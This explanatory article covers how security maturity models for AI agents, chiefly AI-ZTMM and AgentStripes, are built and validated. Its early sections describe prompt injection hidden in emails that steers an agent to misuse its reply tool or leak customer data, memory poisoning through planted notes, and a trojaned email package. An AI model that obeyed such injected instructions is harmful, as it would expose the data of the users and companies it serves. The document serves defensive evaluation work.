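# Validating Security Maturity Models for AI Agent Systems

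## What a security maturity model for AI agents is, and what it means to validate one

A security maturity model for AI agents assigns an organisation, or a single released agent, to one of several ordered levels based on its security controls, which are safeguards such as human approval before an irreversible action. Security teams use these models to see where they stand and what to work on next. Validating a model means gathering evidence that its levels indicate what people think they do.

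Suppose a company's AI agent reads customer email, looks up orders, drafts answers and sends some of them by itself. In a self-assessment, the security team rates its control over the agent's actions as "Advanced", the third of four levels. The head of the team wants to know what they can conclude from this rating. Mok, Jo and Lee (2026) use the same four level names in AI-ZTMM, the model they present in *An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments*. At AI-ZTMM's Advanced level, policy controls what agents do as they run. The organisation has several points at which software can check or block an action, has classified actions by risk, and limits how agents hand tasks and privileges to one another.

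All of that describes the company's security arrangements, not how many attacks they stopped. Mok and colleagues say that their results do not show fewer or less severe incidents at higher maturity levels. If the team answered honestly, the company can claim that the arrangements exist, but it needs separate evidence to show whether a hostile email would still get through.

### AI agents and their security problems

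An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and acts through tools, such as sending email, running code or changing records. Tricking an ordinary chatbot usually produces only a bad answer. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer path for agents, in which hostile input alters the agent's reasoning, the resulting decision changes its memory or calls a tool, the tool changes something in the outside world, and the agent later reads that changed state and acts on it.

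An attacker can write instructions into a message to the email agent, perhaps where no human will see them, and the language model may follow them as if they came from its owner. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. An attacker who can steer the agent can misuse its legitimate tools, for example by using the function for sending replies to send out a customer list. The damage can be wider if the agent works through an employee's account, because it can then reach whatever that employee can reach. It can also last longer if the agent has a memory, because a planted note that a certain supplier's invoices need no checking can still affect what the agent does weeks later. Sotiropoulos,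 Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, include all four problems in a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, and they tie most of the ten to real incidents.

In September 2025 an attacker published a copy of postmark-mcp, a software package that lets AI assistants send email. According to Mok and colleagues, the copy worked normally through 15 versions. The attacker then added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address, leaking password-reset links, login codes and invoices. Email authentication did not prevent this because the messages travelled through legitimate infrastructure.

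Researchers also keep finding new ways to attack agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Two months earlier, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on agents with five partner agencies. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, quotes the guidance's main instruction: until security practices and evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

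### Where maturity models come from

A maturity model places an organisation or product on ordered levels according to the practices it demonstrates. These models began in industrial quality management. Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free* described five stages by which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and others at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the stages to software, and Humphrey took the idea to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute began developing its own framework in November 1986, after a request for a method the US government could use to assess its software contractors.

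The result was the Capability Maturity Model. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes its five levels. At Initial, success depends on individual effort. At Repeatable, basic project management lets teams repeat earlier successes. At Defined, the whole organisation works from one documented process. At Managed, it measures that process and its products, and at Optimizing, it uses the measurements to keep improving.

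Paulk and colleagues call this an ordinal scale, meaning the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Such a scale doesn't support the claim that level 4 is twice as good as level 2, and an average of several departments' levels has no clear meaning.

The levels came with two factual claims that later maturity models tend to repeat, often implicitly. First, Paulk and colleagues argue that each level is a necessary foundation for the next, so skipping levels is counterproductive. For example, an organisation that defines its engineering process before it can manage projects will usually sacrifice the process when a deadline looms. Second, they write that as an organisation matures, its projects should land closer to their targets, vary less around them, and cost less. Either claim could be false even if the levels are well organised. In 1993 there was little evidence about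 the top two levels, Managed and Optimizing, because so few organisations had reached them that Paulk and colleagues defined them partly by analogy with other industries.

*Assessing and Improving Cybersecurity Maturity for SMEs* (Yigit Ozkan and Spruit, 2020) credits the Capability Maturity Model with making maturity models popular and lists several security models that followed it, including the US energy department's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model. Organisations often check themselves against the requirements of such models without a formal appraisal. CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, whose second version dates from 2023, belongs to this family. "Zero trust" means that a user or device is not trusted merely for being inside the network. The model's levels are Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal, and AI-ZTMM uses the same names.

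The email company's level, "Advanced," is a term AI-ZTMM inherited from CISA. CISA used it to grade control over who may reach which resource, while AI-ZTMM uses it to grade control over what an agent does once it has access. Security teams' confidence in the older level therefore does not automatically transfer to the newer one.

### Rating an organisation or rating an agent

AI-ZTMM rates an organisation, while *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates a single released version of an agent. That rating expires when the developer publishes the next version.

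A company and the agent it uses can deserve different ratings. A company may have good logs, sensible approval rules and a careful inventory of its agents, and still buy an email agent that treats the text of incoming messages as instructions. Another company may install a well-built agent and give it an administrator's password. Either rating is therefore a poor substitute for the other when a buyer is assessing an agent or a regulator is assessing a company.

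The choice also affects what evidence a validation study can use. Evidence about an organisation comes from interviews, policies and system settings. Its outcomes are incidents, which are rare, and organisations do not always notice or report them. Evidence about an agent comes from its code, its documentation and its runs. Testers can attack the same release several hundred times and count the successes, so a study of outcomes is much easier to arrange, but its results are less informative about the setting in which a customer will run the agent.

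Little validation has been published for either kind of model. Naik and colleagues found only two other schemes that assess the maturity of the agent itself, a prototype and an industry tool with no published validation. None of the maturity, readiness and governance models for agents that they examined reports how often assessors agree on a level.

### Five questions in the word "validated"

A developer who calls a maturity model "validated" may be referring to any of five questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The table lists the methods that can address each question. Among these methods, an expert panel reviews a model, usually in open discussion, while a Delphi study collects anonymous ratings in successive rounds.

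| Question | Methods that can address it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are the right controls included? | Desk checks, expert panels, Delphi studies, tests against recorded attacks | Whether the controls work |
| Are the levels in the right order? | Expert panels and Delphi studies for opinion; data from many organisations for evidence | Whether a higher level brings more security |
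| Do assessors agree? | Independent ratings of the same organisation or agent | Whether the agreed rating is correct |
| Can organisations use the model? | Pilots | Whether the resulting levels are accurate |
| Do higher levels go with fewer successful attacks? | Attack tests or incident records, compared across levels | Whether the controls caused the difference |

Content validity is whether a model's controls cover what they should and nothing else. If a model doesn't include a control on what an agent writes to its memory, it misses a known route of attack. If it gives credit for having an AI ethics committee, a company can move up a level without making its email agent any harder to trick.

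Saying that a model's levels are in the right order can mean either that organisations acquire controls in that order or that higher-level controls reach their full potential only when the lower-level ones are in place. Paulk and colleagues make the second claim, and accept that an organisation can still benefit from using higher-level practices early. Suppose that, in a hypothetical assessment of 100 organisations, 35 have every control for Advanced but lack one that Initial requires. This would be strong evidence against the first claim but weaker evidence against the second. To test the second, a researcher would have to compare how well the Advanced controls perform in those 35 organisations and in organisations with no controls missing.

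Reliability is the extent to which different assessors, or repeated assessments, give the same ratings and levels. Reliable ratings can still be wrong. For example, two assessors who both accept a written policy as proof that the email agent waits for approval will agree, but both will be wrong if someone has switched the approval step off. Reliability is still necessary, because a level that depends on who happened to assess the company cannot be a good guide to the attacks the company will suffer.

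The remaining question is predictive validity, which is whether a higher maturity level goes with better security outcomes. Most people who see a level called "Advanced" probably assume that someone has checked this. It is also the most expensive question to study, and even clean data would not settle it, because large companies may have both more controls and more attackers.

### Validating a stated use of a level

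The questions that have to be answered depend on how someone wants to use the level. This idea comes from educational testing, where Kane (1990) complained in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but said little about which kinds to collect. Researchers could therefore collect whatever evidence was easiest to get and treat it as a complete answer.

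Kane proposes starting with the intended interpretation of a score. The developer writes out the reasoning that leads from the score to a conclusion or an action, including its assumptions, and then looks for evidence on the most doubtful assumptions. The developer is validating this interpretation and use of the score, so the same maturity level can be valid for one purpose but not for another.

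Kane's framework divides the reasoning into four inferences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide, calls them scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. Naik and colleagues, who apply the framework to their own levels, call the last one decision. The inferences for the email company are as follows.

**Scoring** turns what the assessor saw into a rating. For example, an assessor reads a rule that any reply containing customer data must wait for approval, and gives the control full marks. That rating is sound only if the live system applies the rule.

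**Generalisation** is the step from what this assessment found to what another would have found. Naik and colleagues used language models to judge the maturity levels of 30 public agents. When the models saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents kept their level. In a comparison where the models saw mostly different evidence, only 11 of 22 agents did. A level can evidently depend a good deal on which files an assessor opens.

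**Extrapolation** is the inference from the rating to how the agent behaves outside the assessment. The company has to assume that an agent under Advanced controls resists hostile email better than one under Initial controls. Neither a complete list of controls nor perfect agreement between assessors can show that.

**Decision** leads from the expected conduct to an action, such as letting the agent send all its replies without approval. Suppose a study found that hostile emails succeed 20 times in 100 at Initial and 5 times in 100 at Advanced (invented figures). A company at Advanced that receives 1,000 such emails a year should still expect about 50 to succeed. That may be tolerable if the worst result is an odd reply that staff can correct, but intolerable if the agent can change a supplier's bank details, so the company cannot decide from the level alone.

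Strong evidence at one point in this chain does not make up for missing evidence at another. Naik and colleagues report evidence for parts of scoring and generalisation, but none for decision. They therefore offer their levels for planning improvements, for a structured first look at an agent's safeguards and for research. They rule out using the levels to certify agents, rank them publicly, accept them for deployment or predict incidents, because no validity evidence supports those uses.

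The head of security can likewise state what the "Advanced" rating will be used for. A modest claim would be "Our staff found these controls in place on 1 December, and we will use the gaps to plan next year's work." This requires honest scoring, reasonably stable scores and some grounds for thinking the missing controls are worth having. The claim "Our customers can safely let this agent handle their invoices" requires all four inferences, and nothing published about AI-ZTMM supports the last two.

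### Review that improves a draft and review that tests a finished model

Expert review is among the most common kinds of evidence offered for a maturity model, and the term covers two different activities. Mok and colleagues presented drafts of AI-ZTMM to eleven security experts in six monthly meetings. After each meeting, they revised the model to reflect the points the experts generally agreed on. The experts took no formal vote and gave no numerical ratings. Similarly, feedback from a workshop of about 200 software professionals in April 1992 helped turn version 1.0 of the Capability Maturity Model into version 1.1.

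Review of this kind improves a draft. AI-ZTMM's experts helped to merge overlapping requirements, separate ones that the draft had combined, and clarify the wording of the levels. They also raised practical problems that the literature had not revealed. But the review could hardly have produced a negative verdict, because each objection led to a revision and the people who might have judged the final version had helped to write it. The absence of objections at the end is therefore weak evidence that the model is valid.

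A review that tests a maturity model uses a fixed version of it. The reviewers had no part in writing the model, and they judge each control separately. The developer decides beforehand what result would count as failure. For example, a control might fail if fewer than eight of ten reviewers consider it relevant. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that no independent panel has yet reviewed their list of 40 controls, and they recommend such a review as the first validity study. A review meant to improve the model should come before one that tests it, so that independent reviewers don't spend time on faults a friendly reader would have caught. A developer who wants both kinds of review should keep some experts away from the drafts from the beginning.

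## How levels, controls and scoring rules are put together

Developers rarely state all the claims in their maturity models. Many are implicit in the list of controls, the wording of the levels and the arithmetic that turns ratings into a result. A validator therefore has to examine each of these parts and write down the claims before testing any of them.

AI-ZTMM and AgentStripes are good models to examine because their developers published the rules in detail and the two designs differ a lot. AI-ZTMM gives an organisation five separate levels, with no overall level. AgentStripes gives a release one calculated level, which a single missing safeguard can override.

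### Zero trust and the CISA model

AI-ZTMM extends CISA's zero trust model and inherits some of its assumptions. John Kindervag of Forrester Research proposed zero trust in 2010 to address the limits of perimeter-based network security, according to Mok and colleagues. CISA describes zero trust as an approach that restricts access to the minimum required and continuously verifies that each use of it is legitimate.

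CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* divides security into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Three capabilities apply to every pillar: visibility and analytics (knowing what is happening), automation and orchestration (responding to it automatically), and governance (the policies behind both). An organisation assesses its level for each pillar separately.

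The first version of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model dates from September 2021. When CISA (2023) released the second, it described the model as a gradient that lets agencies make small advances over time. It also added an Initial level because organisations start from different points. That is a sensible reason to plan work in four levels, but it is not evidence that security comes in four grades. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA’s Zero Trust Maturity Model version 2.0 offers continued modernization efforts*, each later level requires more protection, detail and complexity. A validator would want to assess these separately, since an organisation can add complexity without adding protection.

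### AI-ZTMM's controls and levels

Mok and colleagues derived 31 security requirements from OWASP's ten risks for agents and turned the requirements into 41 controls, which they call functions. They left out requirements that merely repeat ordinary IT security. Of the 41 controls, 32 extend existing parts of CISA's model and 9 are new.

| Pillar | What it covers for agents | Extended | New |
|---|---|---|---|
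| Identity | Agents' own identities and credentials, and the privileges they pass on | 7 | 1 |
| Devices and runtime environments | The machines, containers and sandboxes in which agents run | 7 | 0 |
| Networks | Traffic to outside services, tool servers and other agents | 6 | 0 |
| Applications, workloads and agent actions | Tool use, checks before an action, generated code | 7 | 4 |
| Data | Memory, retrieved documents and other material the agent reads | 5 | 4 |

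The 41 controls include 15 that come from counting the three cross-cutting capabilities once for each pillar. The other 26 are specific to one pillar. Eight of the nine new controls are in the last two pillars. They include checking that a tool call fits the task before it runs, inspecting what an agent writes to its long-term memory, and holding back agent-written code until someone approves it.

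The levels describe how far an organisation treats agents as needing their own controls. At Traditional, the email company's agent might share a service account with other software, so nobody could pick out the agent's actions in the logs. At Initial, the agent has its own identifier, and the company keeps a list of the main tools the agent may use. Advanced adds the run-time policies and risk classes described earlier. At Optimal, the controls cover the agent's whole lifecycle, and the company looks for rogue agents and uses what it learns to improve.

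In an assessment, the organisation lists its agents and the actions they can take, then compares its practice with written criteria for each control. The result is a profile with one level per pillar and no total score. The email company's "Advanced" rating for control over the agent's actions therefore applies only to the fourth pillar. The company could still be at Initial for data if nobody checks what the agent remembers.

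Mok and colleagues let each organisation decide the scope of its assessment, how to collect evidence and the order of repairs. They also set no fixed meaning for terms such as "real time", because an industrial control loop requires far shorter delays than an office workflow. This makes the model usable in both settings, but it also means that two companies can reach the same level by different standards.

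A pillar's level also depends on how the ratings of its controls are combined. If nine of the eleven controls in the fourth pillar are at Advanced and two are at Initial, the pillar is at Initial under a rule that takes the lowest rating and at Advanced under one that takes the most common rating. The assessment procedure that Mok and colleagues describe has no rule for combining ratings, so a validator would have to choose one before comparing organisations.

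### AI-ZTMM's rule for risky actions

AI-ZTMM also has a rule for sorting individual actions. An organisation rates each action it has identified as High, Moderate or Low on seven risk factors, and uses those ratings to classify the action as permitted (no prior approval needed), conditional (allowed only with approval or if another condition is met) or prohibited.

Mok and colleagues illustrate the rule with a maintenance agent in a process plant. The agent reads vibration and temperature sensors, looks up maintenance procedures and changes the settings of one unit. The example action is a command to close the unit's coolant valve. If coolant stops flowing for too long, the heat does permanent damage.

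| Factor | High means that the action … | Rating for the valve | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | cannot be undone | High | The valve can reopen, but heat damage is permanent |
| Real-time impact | changes something external at once or within seconds | High | The process changes as soon as the command goes out |
| Data sensitivity | involves personal data, credentials or regulated data | Moderate | The agent uses internal readings and maintenance records |
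| External communication | sends data or commands to an uncontrolled destination | Low | The command stays inside the plant's control network |
| Privilege level | needs administrative or policy-changing rights | Moderate | The agent can change the settings of one approved unit |
| Autonomy level | runs without human confirmation | High | No operator confirms the command |
| Impact scope | affects the organisation, its customers or critical systems | High | Other units and plant safety depend on the valve |

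The rule then works as follows:

1. Count the High ratings. The action is high-risk if there are two or more. It is also high-risk if there is only one but the action meets a critical-risk condition that the organisation set in advance, which the model calls escalation.
2. The action is prohibited if law, regulation, a physical safety requirement or company policy forbids it, or if it lacks a mandatory authorisation. It is also prohibited if it is high-risk and no control could bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
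3. If the action is high-risk but controls could make the risk acceptable, it is conditional.
4. Any other action is permitted.

The valve command has four High ratings, so it is high-risk. Nothing forbids it outright. Human approval, a check that the command fits the task and a check of the command itself could make the risk acceptable, so the command is conditional.

Step 3 covers whether controls could work, not whether anyone has installed them. A plant could correctly classify the valve command as conditional while its agent still closed the valve without asking for approval. Classification is only the first part of the control, so an assessor also has to look for the approval step.

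Mok and colleagues describe the threshold of two High ratings as an operational rule that they refined in their expert sessions, not a value from the literature. On a literal reading of the factors, this threshold can make a harmless action high-risk. Suppose the email agent answers a customer's question about opening hours. Nobody can unsend the message, it goes to an address the company does not control, and no one confirms it first. The reply therefore has at least three High ratings, only one fewer than the valve command, and is high-risk too.

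Conversely, suppose an agent changes the prices shown to every customer, so impact scope is High. If the change goes out in stages, staff can restore the old prices through a set procedure, and someone reviews a sample afterwards, the other factors may all be Moderate or Low. The rule then permits the action without prior approval, unless the company has written an escalation condition for it. A validator could ask experts which of a few dozen such actions need approval and compare their answers with the rule's results.

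### AgentStripes: how good a control is, and how anyone knows

AgentStripes has 40 controls, called capabilities, in 12 areas. One control, for example, caps a run's steps, time and spending. The assessor rates each control 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong), and separately records the evidence for the rating. Each evidence level has a credit, which makes the rating count for less when the evidence is weak.

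| Evidence level | Source | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None: the control could not be assessed | 0.00 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor's tests in a sandbox | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by a third party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 |

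If the email agent's manual describes an excellent approval step, the rating may be 3, but the evidence is only E1. Finding the step in the code raises the evidence to E2. Code evidence can still be misleading, because a setting may switch the step off in production, which only running the agent would reveal. Three controls, such as pinning the versions of outside software, are checked in the code itself, so code evidence for them receives 0.90.

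Runs count only if they meet a specification. For example, to show that an agent keeps untrusted input separate from its instructions, a tester must run at least twenty prompt injection cases from a published suite, held out from the developer, at least five times each. No injected instruction may trigger a consequential action in any run.

### The AgentStripes score

The score combines the ratings, the evidence credits and a severity weight. The weight is 3 for controls whose weakness could do the most harm, 2 for the middle group and 1 for the rest.

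Credit for a control = (rating ÷ 3) × evidence credit

Score = 100 × sum of (weight × credit) ÷ sum of weights

Naik and colleagues give a worked example with ten controls of an invented agent.

| Control | Weight | Rating | Evidence | Credit | Weight × credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | E2 | 0.467 | 1.400 |
| B | 3 | 3 | E2 | 0.700 | 2.100 |
| C | 2 | 2 | E1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| D | 2 | 1 | E2 | 0.233 | 0.467 |
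| E | 2 | 3 | E2 | 0.700 | 1.400 |
| F | 1 | 2 | E2, at 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| G | 1 | 1 | E1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| H | 1 | Not assessed | – | – | – |
| I (emerging) | 2 | 3 | E2 | 0.700 | 1.400 |
| J (emerging) | 2 | 1 | E1 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

Controls A to G add up to 6.8 out of a possible 14, a score of 48.6. Controls I and J are "emerging", meaning that the developers judged these practices not yet common. Emerging controls count only when they raise the score. Control I has a credit of 0.700, which is above the running average, so adding it raises the score to 51.25 (8.2 out of 16). Control J would lower the score, so it is not counted.

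Every 12.5 points earn one level, up to level 7, so a score of 51.25 earns level 4. If the unassessed control H counts as zero, the score falls to 48.24, which earns only level 3. The emerging rule has about as large an effect, since including J and leaving out H would give a score of 47.4, also level 3.

### How the gates override the score

AgentStripes has three gates that keep a release at a low level, whatever its score, until it meets certain requirements.

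| Level | Minimum score | Gate requirement, in addition to those below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 12.5 | A documented purpose, instructions that let others run the agent, clear tool descriptions and protected secrets, each with a rating of at least 1 |
| 2 | 25 | Every safety control has a rating of at least 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 37.5 and 50 | The developer's runs show the safety behaviours |
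| 5 and 6 | 62.5 and 75 | A rerunnable suite or the assessor's sandbox shows them |
| 7 | 87.5 | Independent tests show them |

There are five safety behaviours: the system limits runs, makes failures visible, keeps untrusted input separate from instructions, requires approval or another constraint for consequential actions, and, if the agent runs code, isolates generated code. The level 2 safety controls are these five behaviours and the protection of secrets.

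The final level is the lower of the level the score is high enough for and the highest level the gates allow. If the invented agent in the worked example meets the requirements for levels 1 and 2, the gates allow level 2 at most, because none of its evidence comes from runs. Its score is high enough for level 4, or level 3 if H counts as zero, so its final level is 2 either way.

Even if every control in the model were rated strong on the evidence of its code, the release would score about 71, which is enough for level 5, but would still be at level 2. To reach a higher level, the developer has to run the agent and show that its safeguards work.

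When an assessor cannot check a control that belongs to a gate, the result is a range. If H had been a safety control, the result in the example would have been "level 1, range 1 to 2". A low level can mean either that a safeguard is missing or that nobody saw the relevant file, so Naik and colleagues require anyone who reports a level to report its range too.

In the trial on 30 public agents, the safety gate set the level of 20 agents, the gate for level 1 set the level of 8, the requirement for evidence from runs set the level of one, and the score set the level of only one. No one ran the agents, so none could have gone above level 2. The score might matter more for agents with evidence from runs.

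### What a gate lets through

The gates for levels 1 and 2 depend on how controls are rated, not on the evidence for those ratings, so documentation alone can be enough to pass. Of the 22 agents that passed the level 1 gate, 20 relied on at least one control supported only by documentation.

The definition of a rating also matters. In the version of AgentStripes that Naik and colleagues tested, an agent can earn a 2 for untrusted input by passing outside content to the language model as data, separate from its instructions. They acknowledge that this reduces prompt injection but does not prevent it, since the model can still follow an instruction in the data. In their next version, this separation earns at most a 1. A 2 requires that, after the agent reads outside content, its consequential actions either need approval or come from a list fixed beforehand.

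This change could make the email agent fail the safety gate it previously passed, even if its code stayed the same. A validation result therefore has to include the version of the maturity model it applies to.

### Staged and continuous designs

A staged maturity model, such as the Capability Maturity Model, has a fixed set of required practices for each level, while in a continuous model each area advances along its own scale. AI-ZTMM is continuous across its pillars, since an organisation can be at the Advanced level for networks and the Traditional level for data.

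AgentStripes combines staged gates with a continuous score. Naik and colleagues use staged gates because they think strength elsewhere cannot make up for certain weaknesses. They keep the score continuous because they think agents' architectures differ too much for one sequence of improvements to suit them all.

This combination can make the level jump. In the worked example, the developer could run the existing agent, show that the safety behaviours work, and move from level 2 to at least level 3 without changing any safeguard. This fits the model's stated purpose of measuring demonstrated maturity. But it complicates any study of outcomes, because two releases with identical code can have different levels even though they should suffer the same attacks equally often.

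### Four other schemes and what their levels mean

Other organisations published schemes in 2026 that look similar but measure different things. The *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, rates a company's security programme. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), also from the Alliance, sets out how an agent earns more autonomy. OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model is part of its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*; *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026) describes the model as OWASP presented it in June. *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) is an online questionnaire from the SANS Institute, a training organisation.

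| Scheme | What it rates | Levels | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Maturity Model (Cloud Security Alliance) | A company's programme for securing its use of AI, in 12 categories | 5, from Initial to Efficient | Logs, configurations, registers, training records and similar items for each indicator |
| Agentic Trust Framework (Cloud Security Alliance) | How much autonomy one agent has earned | 4: Intern, Junior, Senior, Principal | Time served, accuracy, security tests, business value, incident record and sign-off |
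| Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model (Poireault) | Whether governance suits the kind of agent in use | 4 for governance, set against 6 kinds of deployment | Fit with a written description of each level |
| Self-assessment (SANS Institute) | AI security across a company, from 15 questions | 5, from Unaware to Optimizing | The company's own answers, at most 2 out of 5 without a document, policy or metric |

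A high level can indicate more autonomy rather than more protection. In the Agentic Trust Framework, an Intern can only read and report, a Junior needs approval for every action, a Senior acts and then notifies someone, and a Principal works independently within its domain. An agent at the top level has passed more checks, but it can also do more damage before anyone steps in. So if Principals had more incidents than Interns, that would not show that the promotion rules had failed.

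The rules for promotion also use a questionable measure. A Junior agent becomes eligible for Senior after four weeks, and one of the requirements is accuracy above 95%. Elsewhere the Cloud Security Alliance states this requirement as the share of recommendations that people accept. A tired reviewer who approves everything raises the acceptance rate without making the agent more accurate, and the framework lists approval fatigue among the main risks at the Junior level.

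OWASP's scheme compares a company's type of AI deployment with its level of governance. Deployments range from AI tools that staff adopt without approval, through assistants built into a vendor's product, to agents that a company builds itself. Governance ranges from Level 0, with no recognition of the risks particular to agents, to Level 3, with continuous oversight and machine-readable policies. A grid of green, yellow and red cells shows whether the two match. A company in a red cell can improve its governance or remove some of the agent's permissions. To validate the scheme, someone would have to test the boundaries between the colours, and testing the governance levels alone would not be enough.

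The SANS questionnaire has five questions on each of three pillars: Protect, Utilize and Govern. Utilize covers how well the security team uses AI for its own work, such as detecting threats, which doesn't make the email agent any harder to trick. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately leaves this subject out of its AI Security Maturity Model. Two products advertised as measuring "AI security maturity" can therefore give the same company different results without either being wrong.

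The standards of evidence also differ widely. In the SANS questionnaire, a policy document is enough to get past the limit of 2, whereas in AgentStripes, documentation is the weakest evidence that earns any credit.

### The claims that need testing

A validator can list what each structure assumes. One assumption is completeness, which developers claim in different ways. Mok and colleagues leave ordinary security controls to CISA's model, so they claim completeness only for the two models together. AgentStripes has no controls for how an organisation manages agents' identities over time or for the security of messages between agents, although both are on OWASP's list of risks. Leaving them out is reasonable for a model of one release if its users know about the omission.

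The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Security Maturity Model has one to three indicators per level in each category, from Level 2 upwards. They were chosen to distinguish one level from the next, so a company that meets an indicator is probably at or near that level. The Alliance does not claim that the model is complete. A validation study should therefore test whether companies that meet an indicator also have the other practices typical of its level, rather than count how many attacks the indicators cover. The study would first have to fix the set of indicators, because companies may replace an indicator with one of their own. According to *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (Mogull, 2026), the structure drew over 600 public comments and suggestions, but the indicators had not yet been through public review when the model came out.

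Each level in AgentStripes includes the requirements of the levels below it, so a release cannot be at level 3 without meeting level 2. This rule guarantees that results follow the order of the levels, so they are not evidence that agents develop in that order. To test the order, a researcher would need to use the individual ratings to count, for example, how many agents resist prompt injection in runs but lack clear tool descriptions. In the AI Security Maturity Model, by contrast, some categories' Level 4 practices assume that other categories have reached Level 3, but this is guidance and not a requirement.

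Thresholds are the points at which a small difference changes the result, such as two High ratings in AI-ZTMM, a safety rating of 2 in AgentStripes, or 95% accuracy in the Agentic Trust Framework. Naik and colleagues set the AgentStripes thresholds and weights by their own judgement, without outside experts, and then tested how much each affected the results. Lowering the safety requirement from 2 to 1 changed the level of 13 of the 30 agents. They also randomly varied the weights, the evidence credits, the width of a level and the rules for incomplete assessments 2,000 times, and no combination changed the level of more than one agent. An expert panel with little time to review AgentStripes should therefore focus on its thresholds rather than on whether a severe weakness deserves a weight of 3 or 4.

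A model can weight its factors implicitly even if its developers choose not to set weights. AI-ZTMM has no explicit weights for its seven risk factors, but its rule counts only High ratings, so every High counts equally and a Moderate counts the same as a Low. For example, sending a message that cannot be recalled adds as much to the count as using administrator rights. The SANS questionnaire has explicit weights, which change with the industry a company selects.

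The models also differ on whether strength in one area can offset weakness in another. SANS limits this by capping the overall stage at one above the Govern stage and at one above the lowest pillar's stage. With equal weights, a company at 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern averages 4, but its overall stage is 3. The Govern cap appears to be redundant, because the lowest pillar's stage is never higher than Govern's.

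AI-ZTMM does not combine its pillar ratings into a total, so a high rating in one pillar cannot offset a low rating in another. If a manager tells the board that the company is "mostly Advanced", that summary again implies that strong pillars make up for weak ones.

AgentStripes lets strength in one control offset weakness in another, except at the gates. One control stops the language model's output from sending the agent to arbitrary web addresses, which an attacker could use to extract customer data. Another requires automated tests. Both have a weight of 2 and neither belongs to a gate. Given equal evidence, an email agent with excellent tests and no limit on web addresses therefore gets the same score as one with excellent limits and no tests. Attack tests could show whether the two agents are equally safe.

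## Desk checks: tracing controls to threats and comparing the model with other frameworks

A validator can test some of a maturity model's claims on paper before assessing any agents. They can trace each control to a threat, check the model against published rules for building maturity models, and compare its controls with those of other frameworks. These desk checks take little effort and catch mistakes, but they don't show whether the controls work.

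### How to trace controls to threats

1. List the threats, and write down the source and version of the list.
2. Derive requirements from each threat. A requirement says what has to be true for the threat to be under control, without naming a product or technique.
3. Link each requirement to the controls that would help meet it, and give a reason for each link.
4. Look for threats with no control (gaps) and controls with no threat (orphans).
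5. Look for duplicates, meaning controls that do the same job, and for circular links, where the only argument for a threat or requirement is a control that the developer already wanted.

Here is an invented matrix for the company with the email agent.

| Threat | Requirement | Approval before customer data goes out | List of permitted recipients | Separate account with limited access | Annual AI innovation report |
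|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in an email | Outside text alone cannot trigger a risky action | ✓ | | | |
| Misuse of the sending function | Data goes only to people who should have it | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Too much access | The agent reaches only what its task needs | | | ✓ | |
| False note planted in memory | Something checks what the agent stores | | | | |

The empty row is a gap, because no control in the model stops a planted note. The empty column is an orphan, a control that matches no threat on the list. Deleting an orphan is often right, but the developer should first check whether it addresses a real threat that is missing from the list.

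The first two controls both help protect against misuse of the sending function, but they are not duplicates, because a tired reviewer may approve a message that the recipient list would have blocked.

A developer who wants to keep the innovation report might add a threat called "insufficient reporting on AI". This fills the empty column, but the link is circular because the threat was added to justify the report. A validator can catch this by asking for evidence of each threat from outside the model.

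### AI-ZTMM's chain and its weak links

Mok and colleagues ran this check on AI-ZTMM. All 10 threats and all 31 requirements lead to at least one of the 41 controls, and every control leads back to a requirement and a threat. They found no circular links. Every threat has controls in at least two of the five pillars. Identity and privilege abuse has the most controls, with 15 across all five pillars.

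Retracing the published links shows that 5 of the 15 in that last count are the same governance control, which AI-ZTMM counts once per pillar.

A single coder extracted the requirements and assigned them to pillars, which is the weak point of the chain. The coder followed a written codebook, and the eleven experts then commented on the result, but reviewing someone else's answer is a weaker check than having a second coder work independently.

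A second coder might have questioned the link for AI-ZTMM's security testing control, under which an organisation tests its agents for prompt injection, drift from the intended task, and tool misuse. The control is linked to only one requirement, on managing autonomy and approving deployments, and that requirement is linked to only two threats: identity and privilege abuse, and rogue agents. The testing control therefore has no link to tool misuse or to goal hijacking, even though AI-ZTMM's own control against prompt injection traces to goal hijacking. The testing control passes the check because it is not an orphan, but its link is hard to defend.

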